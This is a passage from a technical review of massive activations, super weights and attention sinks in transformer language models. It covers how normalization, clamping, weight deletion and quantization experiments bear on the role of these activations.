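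We would expect this pattern if the Llama tokenizers added BOS, making the value identical in every sample, and GPT-2 and Qwen ran without BOS, as they normally do, so that their values varied. The Llama numbers might instead come from a single sample, or the experimenters might have used different number formats for different models.

If BOS is the explanation, the earlier estimate of drift between layers in LLaMA2-13B is also less reliable, because it compared these averages with those of Sun and colleagues. Some or all of the difference could come from the BOS token producing a smaller spike than an average first word, rather than from drift.

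Yu and colleagues' claim of "exactly the same magnitude regardless of the prompt" has a similar problem. Their supporting plot shows the magnitude by layer in Llama-7B, not by prompt. If they ran the model with BOS, the claim would be true at the first token, but it would follow from the architecture and would not be evidence about super weights.

### Why different first words give nearly the same value

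Without BOS, the mask makes the value depend only on the first word. This does not explain why thousands of different first words give similar values, but three parts of the mechanism help explain it.

The fixed attention matrix turns first tokens toward the trigger direction, and RMSNorm gives their rows the same length, so a larger embedding doesn't produce a larger activation. Small differences in alignment also have little effect, because the step-up block's response depends on the squared cosine, which is nearly flat around its maximum. A row with a cosine of 0.98 produces an output only about 4 percent smaller than a perfectly aligned row, because $0.98^2 \approx 0.96$.

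The flat maximum helps only if the rows are close to it. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11.5 degrees. Turning a perfectly aligned row by that angle reduces the output by 4 percent, but turning a row from 45 to 56.5 degrees reduces it by 39 percent. The 0.98 is only illustrative, and the actual angles may be much larger.

There is some reason to think that some of the spike tokens' rows are far from the flat part of the curve. If every row were within 11.5 degrees of the trigger direction, any two rows would be within 23 degrees of each other and would have a cosine of at least 0.92. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted the similarities among spike tokens just before the step-up block in LLaMA2-7B. They describe these rows as varying from token to token, unlike the rows after the block, but they do not give the similarity values in the text. Values well below 0.92 would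 confirm that at least some rows are far from the flat part.

The size could be stable even then. Split a normalized row into a part along the trigger direction $s$ and a remainder $r$ perpendicular to it:

$$h = a\,s + r, \qquad a^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2 = d$$

The output in a spike channel is about $\lambda a^2$. The direction of the remainder $r$ has almost no effect, because the other eigenvalues are small. Two words with very different remainders can therefore produce nearly the same spike, as long as $a$ is the same. Since the row's total length is fixed, $a$ is the same whenever the remainder takes up the same share of it.

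The output depends on the square of $a$, so its relative spread is about twice that of $a$. If this account is right, the measured spread implies that $a$ varies over the first tokens by about 2.8 percent in LLaMA2-7B and about 0.6 percent in LLaMA2-13B. The rows of different first words therefore agree closely along one direction, however much they differ in the thousands of others. Why training makes them agree so closely remains unexplained.

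Unlike the first token, full stops and line breaks can attend to earlier tokens under the causal mask, and they appear to resemble first tokens only imperfectly. In the one hidden state from LLaMA2-7B with published values, the spike at the first full stop or line break was 31 percent as large as the spike at the first token. If both spikes follow the squared-cosine rule, the full stop or line break's cosine with the trigger direction was about 55 percent of the first token's.

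### Qwen3-4B, a model without BOS

Shi and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B partly because it has no dedicated start token. Without one, they argue, a constant state at the first position cannot come from a fixed embedding. They gave the model tasks including commonsense questions, mathematics problems, logical reasoning and open-ended continuation.

Shi and colleagues found that the length of the first token's row followed the same course through the layers for every input. The pattern of activations within the row stayed similar from layer 7 onward, and the cosine similarity between the first-token rows of different inputs remained nearly unchanged. They conclude that both the size and the direction of the row are highly consistent across tasks and inputs.

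They present these results as plots, without a standard deviation to compare with the 5.5 percent in LLaMA2-7B. More seriously, they do not say whether the inputs began with different tokens. The range of tasks is irrelevant to the first token's row, because later tokens cannot affect it. Two mathematics problems that begin with different words would be a better test than a mathematics problem and a story that both begin with "The". If the experimenters put the inputs into a chat format, every input might have begun with the same marker, which would have acted as a BOS token.

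Two experiments partly fill this gap by showing that the spike does not need a particular first word. Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran a vocabulary test that included the related Qwen3-8B, and Mao and colleagues used random-token sequences. But only the 100-sequence measurements on the two LLaMA2 models include a published figure for how much the spike's size changes with the first word.

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), which tracks the values as models learn, assumes that they vary little across inputs and cites this to justify using a small sample. The sample includes only natural sentences, because the effects of unusual inputs would be unpredictable. The paper therefore does not support constancy for strings of symbols or other atypical prompts.

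### Where the text does matter

The number and position of the spikes can depend on the text. LLaMA2-7B has four massive activations when the text contains a full stop or a line break, and two when it contains neither. Moving the first full stop moves a spike with it. LLaMA2-13B comes closest to a fixed position, with two massive activations at the first token in every text that Sun and colleagues tried.

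In Mixtral-8x7B, the number of massive activations depends on the wording of the input, because they can occur at delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-70B, they can also occur at digits, but only in some contexts. For example, in a copyright notice that included the year 2024, the first word and the token "2" both had massive activations.

Adding a single token at the beginning can change which token carries the spike. Oh and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B a short text that began with "Summer". Without BOS, the massive activations appeared at "Summer" and at the first full stop. With BOS in front, they appeared at BOS and the full stop, but no longer at "Summer". When they put BOS after the first full stop instead, BOS did not spike. LLaMA2-13B behaved the same way, except that it never had a spike at the full stop. In these two models, the first token spikes whether or not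 it is BOS, and BOS does not spike just because it is BOS.

When Sun and colleagues added BOS to Mixtral's input, some of the massive activations moved to BOS. The massive activations at line breaks disappeared in the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, but in the other fine-tuned models they examined, the positions and values stayed largely the same.

In Google's Gemma models, the identity of the first token matters much more. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) compared runs with and without BOS on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold". Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only with BOS. Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters still had them without BOS, but the activations were much smaller.

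Almost any first token produces a spike in LLaMA2-7B, unlike in the three models that lose their spikes without BOS. When BOS is present, the value at the first position in these models is constant because of the mask, so variation could only be measured without BOS, where they have no massive activation. The comparison uses a single short text, and another first word might still produce a spike in these models. But it shows that being first is not always sufficient, and that the 5.5 percent spread in LLaMA2-7B cannot be used as an estimate for models in general.

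## What later attention layers do with it

Each block applies RMSNorm to the residual stream, limiting the magnitude of every entry to $\sqrt d$ before the learned gain, so no attention head receives the raw value of 2,500. After normalization, a row with a massive activation looks very different from the others.

### From a huge value to a fixed vector

Suppose a model has $d = 4{,}096$ channels, two of which are spike channels, and its ordinary entries are about 0.5 in magnitude. RMSNorm divides each row by its root mean square. For three invented tokens, this gives:

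| Token | Spike channels before | Root mean square | Spike channels after | Size of ordinary entries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large spike | 2,500 and −1,500 | 45.6 | 54.9 and −32.9 | 0.011 |
| Small spike | 800 and −480 | 14.6 | 54.8 and −32.9 | 0.034 |
| No spike | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 1 |

After the division, the huge values are moderate, below the limit of 64. Because they make up nearly all of the row's length, they also make the divisor large, which shrinks the ordinary entries almost to zero. These entries are about 90 times smaller at the token with the large spike than at the token without one. They hold most of the row's information about the word, so an attention head receives little information to identify it.

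The two spike tokens end up with almost identical rows, although one spike is three times as large as the other. Even if their ordinary entries were completely unrelated, the rows would have a cosine similarity of 0.9994. This fits the similarities close to 1 that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found among spike tokens after the step-up block.

LayerNorm, which also subtracts the row's mean, has almost the same effect. In the example, the two large values shift the mean by only 0.24. Sun and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B with Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm, on a text where the word "Who" and a line break had massive activations. In both models, the two tokens' normalized rows were extremely similar.

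The learned gain can then strengthen or weaken the spike channels, but it applies the same factors to every token, so nearly identical rows remain nearly identical. Earlier research found that removing one unusually large gain factor from LLaMA2-13B wrecks the model, and Sun and colleagues point out that this factor belongs to channel 2100, one of the model's two spike channels.

### Keys that hardly vary

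A head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized row $\tilde h$ by the matrix $W_K$. At a spike token, only the spike channels contribute much. If $C$ is the set of spike channels and $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_K$, then

$$k = W_K^\top \tilde h \approx \sum_{i \in C} \tilde h_i\, w_i$$

In LLaMA2-7B, each key has 128 entries, but two rows of $W_K$ can span at most two dimensions. The values in the spike channels keep a nearly fixed ratio, so the keys lie close to a single direction within that plane. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the keys of spike tokens typically occupy one or two dimensions, while the keys of other tokens spread over a much larger region.

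The derivation leaves out position encoding. Llama models rotate each key by an amount that depends on the token's position. The first token's key stays fixed because its position never changes, but a full stop can occur anywhere, so its key has a fixed direction only before the rotation.

A fixed key gives a head something stable to aim at. Attention scores are scaled dot products, so if the queries of many different tokens share a component along the spike token's key, that key gets a similar advantage every time. Suppose its score is higher than each of $n$ other scores by a gap $g$. The softmax then gives it the share

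$$\frac{e^g}{e^g + n}$$

When the spike token's attention score before the softmax is 5 higher than that of each of 100 other tokens, it becomes an attention sink and receives 60 percent of the attention. A gap of 7 raises its share to 92 percent.

Sun and colleagues averaged the attention scores before softmax over the heads of each layer in LLaMA2-7B, using a multiple-choice prompt. Starting at layer 3, the first layer that can read the massive activations, most of the attention went to the two tokens that carried them. Those tokens' scores were only slightly positive, but many of the other scores were negative, so the two tokens drew most of the attention partly because the others scored so low. The same pattern appeared in LLaMA2-13B and Phi-2.

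Some heads have no sink, even though they receive the same normalized rows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the difference to where the queries lie. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to the spike token's key than to the other keys, while in a head without a sink they are about equally far from both. The main text illustrates this with a two-dimensional map of one head of each kind, made with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbours together but distorts distances. The map therefore doesn't measure how much closer the queries are to the spike token's key, and attention scores also depend on the lengths of the vectors.

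### The bias that the values add

The value vector of a spike token is nearly constant for the same reason as its key. To see what this does to the output of a head, Sun and colleagues split the sum for token $t$ into two parts:

$$\sum_{i \le t} A_{ti}\, v_i = \sum_{i \in S} A_{ti}\, v_i + \sum_{i \notin S} A_{ti}\, v_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of tokens with massive activations, $A_{ti}$ is the share of attention that token $t$ gives to token $i$, and $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$. In LLaMA2-7B, with the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $S$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first part of the sum was nearly the same for every token. Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other short prompts in layers 3, 15 and 30, and within each layer the first part was very similar across prompts.

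"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" concludes that the model uses the tokens carrying super activations to add a constant to the output of attention, much as a bias term would. The paper calls this an implicit attention bias because the architecture has no parameter for it.

The evidence consists of plots without a similarity score, and the bias is not strictly constant. If all the tokens in $S$ have the same value vector $v_S$, the first part is $\pi_t v_S$, where $\pi_t$ is the total share of attention that token $t$ gives to them. Its direction is fixed, but its size depends on $\pi_t$. A token that gives 90 percent of its attention to the tokens in $S$ receives twice as much of the bias as one that gives 45 percent.

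The sink's second effect is to leave only $1 - \pi_t$ of the attention for the remaining tokens, so a head that sends 90 percent of its attention to the sink passes on very little from the rest of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put more weight on this effect. In their account, sinks regulate how much each head contributes and steer some heads toward nearby tokens.

Which effect matters more depends on the length of $v_S$. If it is close to zero, the sink mostly reduces the head's output, and if it is long, the head adds a substantial constant. Neither paper reports the length, but one observation favours a short vector. In layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the entries within the query, key and value vectors of spike tokens vary much less than those of other tokens. If the entries are centred on zero, vectors with so little variation must be short.

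### What happens to the sink without the spike

A spike could produce a sink in this way, but that does not establish that trained models depend on this route. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that have strong sinks and hardly any spikes, so sinks do not always require spikes. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that adding a gate to attention in Pythia-410M weakened the sinks and cut the largest activation from 17,536 to 378, but this joint decrease does not settle whether the sinks depended on the spikes.

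A more direct test is to remove the spike from a trained model and see whether the sink survives. Li (2026) did this in three models in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*. In each model, Li clamped the three channels with the largest massive activations at every boundary between layers, either to zero or to their median at that layer. Li also clamped three random channels for comparison. The texts were 128 tokens long and began with BOS. The table shows the average share of attention that went to BOS.

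| Model | Normalization | Clamped channels | Normal | Clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | 447, 378, 138 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | LayerNorm | 130, 357, 966 | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 788, 1384, 4062 | 0.675 | 0.049 |

The sink disappeared in Llama-3-8B but not in the other two models, where attention to BOS stayed the same or rose. Clamping random channels in Llama-3-8B changed nothing to three decimal places.

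Li describes the effect in Llama-3-8B as surgical, because other common attention patterns seemed unaffected. The average attention that a token gives to itself went from 0.047 to 0.044, and the attention it gives to the previous token went from 0.046 to 0.040. But these numbers are close to what a model would produce if it had no attention patterns at all. If every token in a 128-token text spread its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, the averages would be:

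| Measure | Normal | Clamped | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to BOS | 0.675 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| Attention to the token itself | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Attention to the previous token | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.37 | 3.84 | 3.88 |

The last column is calculated, not measured, and assumes that Li averaged over all positions. Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention, and the highest possible average here is 3.88. An average of 3.84 would mean that attention had become almost uniform in nearly every head, including heads that normally attend to the previous token. The clamp therefore seems to have removed much more than the sink.

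Clamping ruined the predictions of all three models. Llama-3-8B had the largest increase in loss, to 14.1, which is worse than the 11.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a badly damaged model might lose its attention sinks along with everything else.

Two observations still suggest that the spike plays a direct part in Llama-3-8B's sink. GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks despite heavy damage, so damage alone does not always remove a sink. The fall in Llama-3-8B also begins at layer 3, just after the spike normally enters, before errors have had much time to build up.

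Li concludes that models with RMSNorm and full rotary position encoding send the sink signal through a few channels, while LayerNorm models produce sinks in some other way. This fits the data, but the three models also differ in size, training text and feed-forward design. LayerNorm can also turn spike tokens into nearly constant vectors, as it does in Phi-2, so the type of normalization alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Li lists the sample of eight sequences as a limitation, and notes that clamping a whole channel is a stronger intervention than changing only the massive activations.

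### GPT-2's sink and the query bias

GPT-2 looks like a clear case of a sink that doesn't need the spike, but another experiment complicates this. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the 124-million-parameter version of the model. GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query, which Llama models do not have. As a result, the score of each token $j$ includes a term that is the same whichever token is asking:

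$$\Delta_j = b_Q^\top W_K^\top x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the row of token $j$. This term is much larger for the first token than for any other. The first layer's feed-forward block turns GPT-2's learned vector for the first position into one with massive activations. These fall in the same channels to which $b_Q^\top W_K^\top$ gives the most weight. The shared component of the queries, which has to be inferred in Llama models, is an explicit parameter here.

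Ran-Milo and colleagues then disabled one part of this mechanism at a time. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, math problems and code. In layers 4 to 11, they measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
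| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three spike channels | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 |

The spike channels contribute to the attention sink, which lost about a third of its strength when the keys were computed without them. They are not the only source, since half of the sink remained without the feed-forward blocks, which normally produce the massive activations.

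This appears to contradict Li's result for GPT-2, where clamping three spike channels had no effect on the sink. The results probably differ because Ran-Milo and colleagues intervened after the normalization step, while Li intervened before it. Ran-Milo and colleagues left the massive activations in the stream, so LayerNorm still shrank the other channels. With the key weights for the spike channels removed, the keys were computed only from those shrunken entries. Li removed the large values themselves, so LayerNorm restored the other channels to full size. If those channels also mark the first position, they could have maintained the sink.

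Clamping the same three channels in GPT-2 after normalization instead of before would test this explanation. It would also show whether Li's null result means that GPT-2 doesn't use the spike or only that it has a backup.

### Which comes first

If the spike causes the sink, it has to appear first. Li compared the layer where the largest activation at BOS increases most with the layer where attention to BOS increases most. The spike never came after the sink. It came two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama-3-8B.

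The spike most clearly precedes the sink in the two models whose sinks survived the clamping, so coming first evidently doesn't make the spike the cause. In Llama-3-8B, where the causal evidence is strongest, the spike and the sink appear at the same layer. Their order is ambiguous because attention runs before the feed-forward block within each layer. If Li recorded the values at the end of a layer, the sink jumped before the feed-forward block had written the spike. If Li recorded them at the start, the sink jumped as soon as the heads could read the spike.

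Shi and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3-4B. Their attention map for layer 7 already shows a sink at the first token, although the massive activation arises only in that layer's feed-forward block. They point out that the block's output therefore cannot cause the sink. They suggest that the first token's row already has a rigid direction before layer 7 and that the feed-forward block then amplifies it.

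Yet they then call attention sinks a downstream consequence of the collapse that massive activations cause. Their own observation means this can be true only of layers after layer 7, if at all. They do not give numbers for the sink's strength in layers 7 and 8, which would show how much the spike adds.

A sink can form before the spike because attention heads respond to a row's direction rather than its size. The step-up block can single out the first token only because its row already points in a distinctive direction, and a head can use that direction too. On this reading, whatever makes the direction distinctive produces both the early sink and the spike. The spike then replaces a row that still depends on which word comes first with a nearly constant one, and later layers can build stronger and more reliable sinks on that constant row.

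Shi and colleagues also tried to weaken the sink by zeroing the channels of the first token's attention input that have the largest RMSNorm gains, from layer 7 on. The sink became weaker but did not disappear. Because they chose the channels by gain rather than by activation, this doesn't show how much of the sink depended on the spike.

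## What happens when it is removed, restored or rounded

Li clamped whole channels at every layer. Sun and colleagues made a smaller change. They set the massive activations to zero at just one layer, the same way they edited one layer to replace the activations with their averages. One edit is enough because the skip connections carry the zeros to later layers.

### Setting the activations to zero

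In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing four values raised perplexity to infinity on all three text datasets and cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Random guessing would score about 40 percent, because three of the tests have two possible answers and the other two usually have four. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing two values raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729 and cut accuracy from 71.94 to 37.50 percent.

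Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm, but this control changes each entry by only about 0.2, while zeroing the massive activations changes each by hundreds or thousands. Setting the massive activations to their averages is a better check. This was also harmless, so the model tolerates edits at these positions as long as the values stay large.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found the same contrast in small models, using randomly chosen activations as the control. In Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest activations cut accuracy from 41.2 to 21.1 percent, while zeroing six random ones left it at 40.6. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, 59.4 percent of predictions survived small, deliberately harmful changes to the input, but only 2.0 percent did without the four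 largest activations. They argue that massive activations make a network's response more stable around each input. But the GPT model's ordinary accuracy also fell, from 63.5 to 26.0 percent, so the loss of stability could be part of the general damage.

Larger models do not all collapse. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the zeroing test with a BOS token in front of the text. These are some of its WikiText perplexities:

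| Model | Original | Massive activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

The paper found no reliable way to predict which models would fail, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worst in models whose activations rise abruptly, stay level and then fall abruptly, as in LLaMA2-7B.

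Incomplete removal could explain part of this tendency. In Falcon-2-11B, the massive activations grow in several steps across the middle layers. Zeroing them where they first appear removes only the first step, and later blocks may still add the rest. Measuring the activations again in later layers would show whether the models unharmed by zeroing work without them or rebuild them.

Not every large channel is important. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removed channel 291, which was chosen for its magnitude, from Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on a small set of maths problems fell by only about 4 percent. That model's massive activations are in channels 788 and 1384, so the experiment did not measure how much the model depends on them.

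### Deleting the weight

Yu and colleagues intervened one step earlier, at the weight. They tested Llama-7B on seven sets of questions, on which guessing would score about 29 percent on average. One set, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage without offering choices.

| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | LAMBADA | C4 perplexity | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 73.51% | 7.08 | 5.67 |
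| Zero 7,000 other large weights | 69.22% | 69.88% | 7.57 | 6.08 |
| Zero the super weight | 35.14% | 0.52% | 763.65 | 1,211.11 |
| Zero the super weight, restore the super activation | 50.09% | 12.79% | 476.23 | 720.57 |

Zeroing the weight shrinks the largest activation by 75 percent, but this does not easily explain the collapse in the third row, because RMSNorm would cancel most of the drop. If channel 3968 fell from 1,000 to 250 while the ordinary entries stayed at about 0.5, its normalized value would fall only from 64.0 to 63.5.

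The collapse would make more sense if the remaining quarter were in a different channel. The normalized row would then point in a very different direction, and the first token would give later attention heads different keys and values. This would also fit Yu and colleagues' finding that attention sinks survive the deletion although the model's quality does not, because the row would still contain a value large enough to dominate it. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) eliminated the whole spike by removing the early feed-forward block's entire output at the BOS token in Llama-3-8B, and the sink disappeared.

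Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion in five models in 2026. Each cell gives the value before and after zeroing the weights.

| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
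| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 1 | 8.08 → ∞ | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → ∞ | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |

Perplexity rose sharply in all five models, so the original finding extends beyond Llama-7B. But OLMo-7B's accuracy on ARC-Easy stayed far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Subramanian and colleagues note that a multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank a few fixed answers, which it may still be able to do when it can no longer generate text. They also suggest that a larger model has more capacity to absorb the damage. The ranking argument cannot be the whole explanation, because OLMo-1B has a similar perplexity after the deletion and its accuracy on the same test drops almost to chance.

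The published directory lists four super weights for OLMo-7B, but the experiment zeroed only two. It is unclear which two, because the paper's methods section describes choosing them by magnitude, while its results table credits the coordinates to Yu and colleagues. Zeroing all four would show whether the other two protect the model's accuracy.

### Putting the activation back

If the super weight acts only through the super activation, restoring the activation should repair the model. Yu and colleagues tested this by zeroing the weight and writing the super activation back into the hidden state at the layer where it normally appears. Mean accuracy rose from 35.14 to 50.09 percent, or 43 percent of the way back. (Their text gives 49.94 and a recovery of 42 percent, but the seven scores in the table average 50.09.)

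Even this figure may be too high, because the table may contain a copying error. The restored model's scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, 56.93 and 70.01, match the undamaged model's to the second decimal, which is unlikely for a model whose C4 perplexity is still 476. On the other five tests, restoration recovers 31 percent of the combined drop in score. It undoes even less of the damage to perplexity, only about 10 percent on either dataset when measured on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to the loss that training minimizes.

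The weight at [3968, 7003] affects only channel 3968 of the block's output. If Yu and colleagues had restored that channel exactly at every token, the hidden state would have been identical to the original and the model would have recovered completely. The remaining damage must therefore come from channel 3968 at tokens they did not restore, unless the value they wrote back was slightly wrong.

They may have missed a smaller spike, since LLaMA2-7B has one at the first full stop or line break and Llama-7B may too. If so, the remaining damage would still involve a super activation. Alternatively, the weight may matter at ordinary tokens, where its contributions are small but may still be as large as many ordinary activations. Restoring channel 3968 at delimiters alone, and then at ordinary tokens alone, would distinguish these explanations.

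Yu and colleagues conclude that super activations only partly explain how super weights work. Their experiment supports this if "super activation" means the single value they restored. If the term also covers smaller spikes at other tokens, the share of performance they recovered is only a lower bound on what super activations contribute.

Restoring the super weight may not be enough either. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) compressed LLaMA2-7B by replacing weight matrices with simpler approximations, then fine-tuned the model, which brought the super weight back to within 0.0001 of its original value. But a layer without a super weight gave qualitatively the same results, and the paper concludes that restoring the super weight is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the activations.

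### Which words take over

Deleting the super weight also changes which words the model predicts. Yu and colleagues averaged Llama-7B's predictions over 500 prompts from LAMBADA. Without the weight, "the" became roughly twice as likely, a full stop about five times as likely and a comma about ten times as likely. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. After the deletion, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 percent.

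They interpret this as evidence that super weights suppress stopwords, common words with little meaning of their own. Apple's summary also describes the super activation as biasing the model away from stopwords.

A simpler explanation is that the damaged model can no longer use the context. Without context, the best prediction is a token that is common in all text, and "the", full stops and commas are among the most common in English. Any equally severe damage might then have the same effect. A fair test would compare the pruned model with one damaged elsewhere to the same perplexity, but Yu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

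### Making the weight larger

Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weight by factors from 0 to 3. At zero, accuracy falls almost to the level of guessing. Some amplification slightly improves it:

| Model | Original accuracy | Best accuracy with amplified weight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 70.12% | 70.51% |
| Llama-13B | 72.39% | 72.49% |
| Llama-30B | 75.27% | 75.33% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.05% | 74.09% |

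These gains are weak evidence that a larger super weight is better. Yu and colleagues chose the best factor for each model on the same tests they used to report the improvement, so random variation alone could produce small gains. The largest gain on any test, 1.1 points on WinoGrande for Llama-7B, amounts to about 14 of 1,267 questions.

Normalization may explain why removing a super activation and amplifying it have different effects. If a second channel holds a value a quarter as large as the super activation, tripling the super activation would turn the normalized row by only about 9 degrees, while removing it would turn the row by about 76 degrees.

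### Why one large value spoils the rounding of the others

Quantization saves memory and computing time by rounding a model's numbers to a coarse grid. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, describe a common version. If the largest value is not clipped, it rounds each number $h_j$ to the nearest multiple of a step $s$:

$$Q(h)_j = s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{h_j}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max_j |h_j|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

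With $b = 8$ bits, there are 127 steps on each side of zero. The largest activation in the LLaMA2-7B hidden state that Sun and colleagues reported is 2,622, so a single grid for the whole hidden state would have a step of 20.6. Every activation with a magnitude below 10.3 would round to zero. The median magnitude is 0.2 and the hundredth-largest is 10.6, so only about 100 of the 40,000 activations would remain nonzero.

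Without the four massive activations, the largest value would be 156.9 and the rounding step would be 1.24. Nearly a tenth of the activations would then round to a nonzero value. This is a large improvement, but the remaining large values still make the step too large for most of the activations.

*Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in t5-small, a small translation model. In one layer, the largest channel reaches about 9,531, while the median channel reaches 72, which is less than one 8-bit step. The quantized model produced incoherent text. A set of large channels caused the failure, rather than a super activation at one token, but the rounding arithmetic is the same.

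Giving each token its own rounding grid limits the problem to the tokens with massive activations. RMSNorm does not solve it at those tokens, because dividing a token's whole vector by one number leaves the ratios between its entries unchanged. The input to the down-projection that writes the spike has the same problem. *SignRot* (Gim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured a value of 1,510 in that input in LLaMA2-7B, which gives an 8-bit rounding step of 11.9 for the token's entire intermediate vector.

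### Holding the value out

As a simple remedy, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2024 replacing the super activation with the median before rounding, then restoring the original after converting the rounded values back to 16-bit numbers. They tested this with 8-bit weights and activations, giving each token its own rounding grid.

SmoothQuant shrinks large activation channels and enlarges the matching weights to compensate. It needs sample data to choose the scaling, while the hold-out method does not. On the three original Llama models, holding out one value achieved 71 to 83 percent of SmoothQuant's improvement over plain rounding. These percentages are imprecise because they come from perplexity differences of about 0.1, and the published perplexities are rounded. The 71 percent reported for Llama-13B could be anywhere from 57 to 86 percent.

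For models without a SmoothQuant result, Yu and colleagues instead measure the share of the total rounding loss that the method recovers. Using this measure for all the models makes them comparable. The last two columns for the original Llama models are recalculated from the published perplexities.

| Model | Full precision, WikiText-2 | Plain 8-bit | Value held out | Loss recovered, WikiText-2 | Loss recovered, C4 |
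|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 60% | 60% |
| Llama-13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 45% | 50% |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 45% | 38% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 | 9% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | 14% | 25% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | 84% | 60% |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | 76% | 78% |

The method works well on OLMo but hardly at all on LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. Yu and colleagues suggest that Mistral's learned normalization gains already suppress the super activation. In LLaMA2-7B, a second massive activation at the same token probably limits the benefit. Holding out the larger activation, 2,622, leaves 1,547 in the row, so the rounding step shrinks by only 41 percent. Mistral-7B may have the same problem, since the related Mixtral model has two massive channels of similar size.

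Perplexity may also understate the remaining loss. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested 4-bit activations and found that settings which raised perplexity by 6 to 16 percent cut accuracy on factual questions by 10 to 23 percent. Facts that few other models knew were the most likely to disappear. Their result may not carry over to 8 bits, where the errors are much smaller, but it is a reason to test the hold-out method on factual questions too.

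The super weight causes a similar problem when the weights are rounded in blocks. Yu and colleagues clipped the largest weights in each block, rounded the rest to 4 bits and then restored the super weight at 16-bit precision. This reduced the accuracy lost with large blocks, which take less storage because they need fewer scales. They chose the clipping threshold using 500 text samples, so this method needs data, unlike the one for activations.

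A newer compression method protects entire columns of weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) found that rounding errors spread from a super weight to its small neighbours, and that the column's huge input then amplifies them. With an input of 1,510, an error of 0.01 in any weight of the column changes the output by about 15. In LLaMA2-7B, one such column caused 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in loss under the baseline method. Keeping four columns at 16-bit precision avoids this and takes almost no extra storage.

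### What newer methods do instead

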